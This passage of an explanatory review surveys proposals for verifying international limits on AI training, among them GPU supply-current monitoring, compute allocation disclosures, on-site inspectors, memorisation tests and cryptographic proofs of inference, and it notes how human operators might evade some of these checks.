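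The case for starting with inference is that the Verifier may only need to establish that no training is taking place, which physical measurements can help to show. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that a graphics chip drew during permitted work, and used the recordings to detect anything unusual. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would mean more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. An operator who secretly trained a model while the Verifier was recording the permitted work could also make the monitor miss later training. The current also does not show which data the operator used.

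*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes stronger measures, such as wiping the computers' memory every few minutes so new checkpoints cannot accumulate. Its author guesses that any one of several such measures would make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that working around them would take at least a year.

Lui warns against devoting most technical and political effort to this work, but doesn't dismiss it. Training verification is arguably harder, but an agreement that relies only on inference checks can't permit limited training. *AViD Workshop 2026* also lists assurance of training as a direction for future research, and gives the amount of compute as an example.

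Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would begin with a simpler measure, in which companies report how they divide their compute between purposes such as AI research and serving customers, and outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. PoTD has the same weakness, because the Verifier starts from a known model and learns nothing about runs the developer never declared.

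Writers also disagree about whether to wait for better tools. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown need not wait. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to code, work logs and records of computer use. If the inspectors could also use the checkpoints and training data on a company's own machines, they could run memorisation tests without taking either away.

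Memorisation tests are a small part of these plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* listed them in 2025 as one way to check a training transcript. *AViD Workshop 2026* covers proofs, recomputation, secure hardware and physical sensors but does not mention memorisation tests, and the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not use them.

Faster cryptographic proofs of inference should make private memorisation tests more practical by reducing the computation they need, because calculating a loss also means running a model forward on a text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a response came from a particular committed model, and suggests that they could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

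An inference-only agreement would also need a list of permitted models, and governments might want to know what those models were trained on. Memorisation tests could help with an existing model if the developer kept its checkpoints and a record of the data order. But a developer who trained the model before any agreement would not have used a data-derived seed. The Verifier could still check whether the reported data fit the checkpoints, but would have much less protection against a second dataset that the developer had constructed to fit them.
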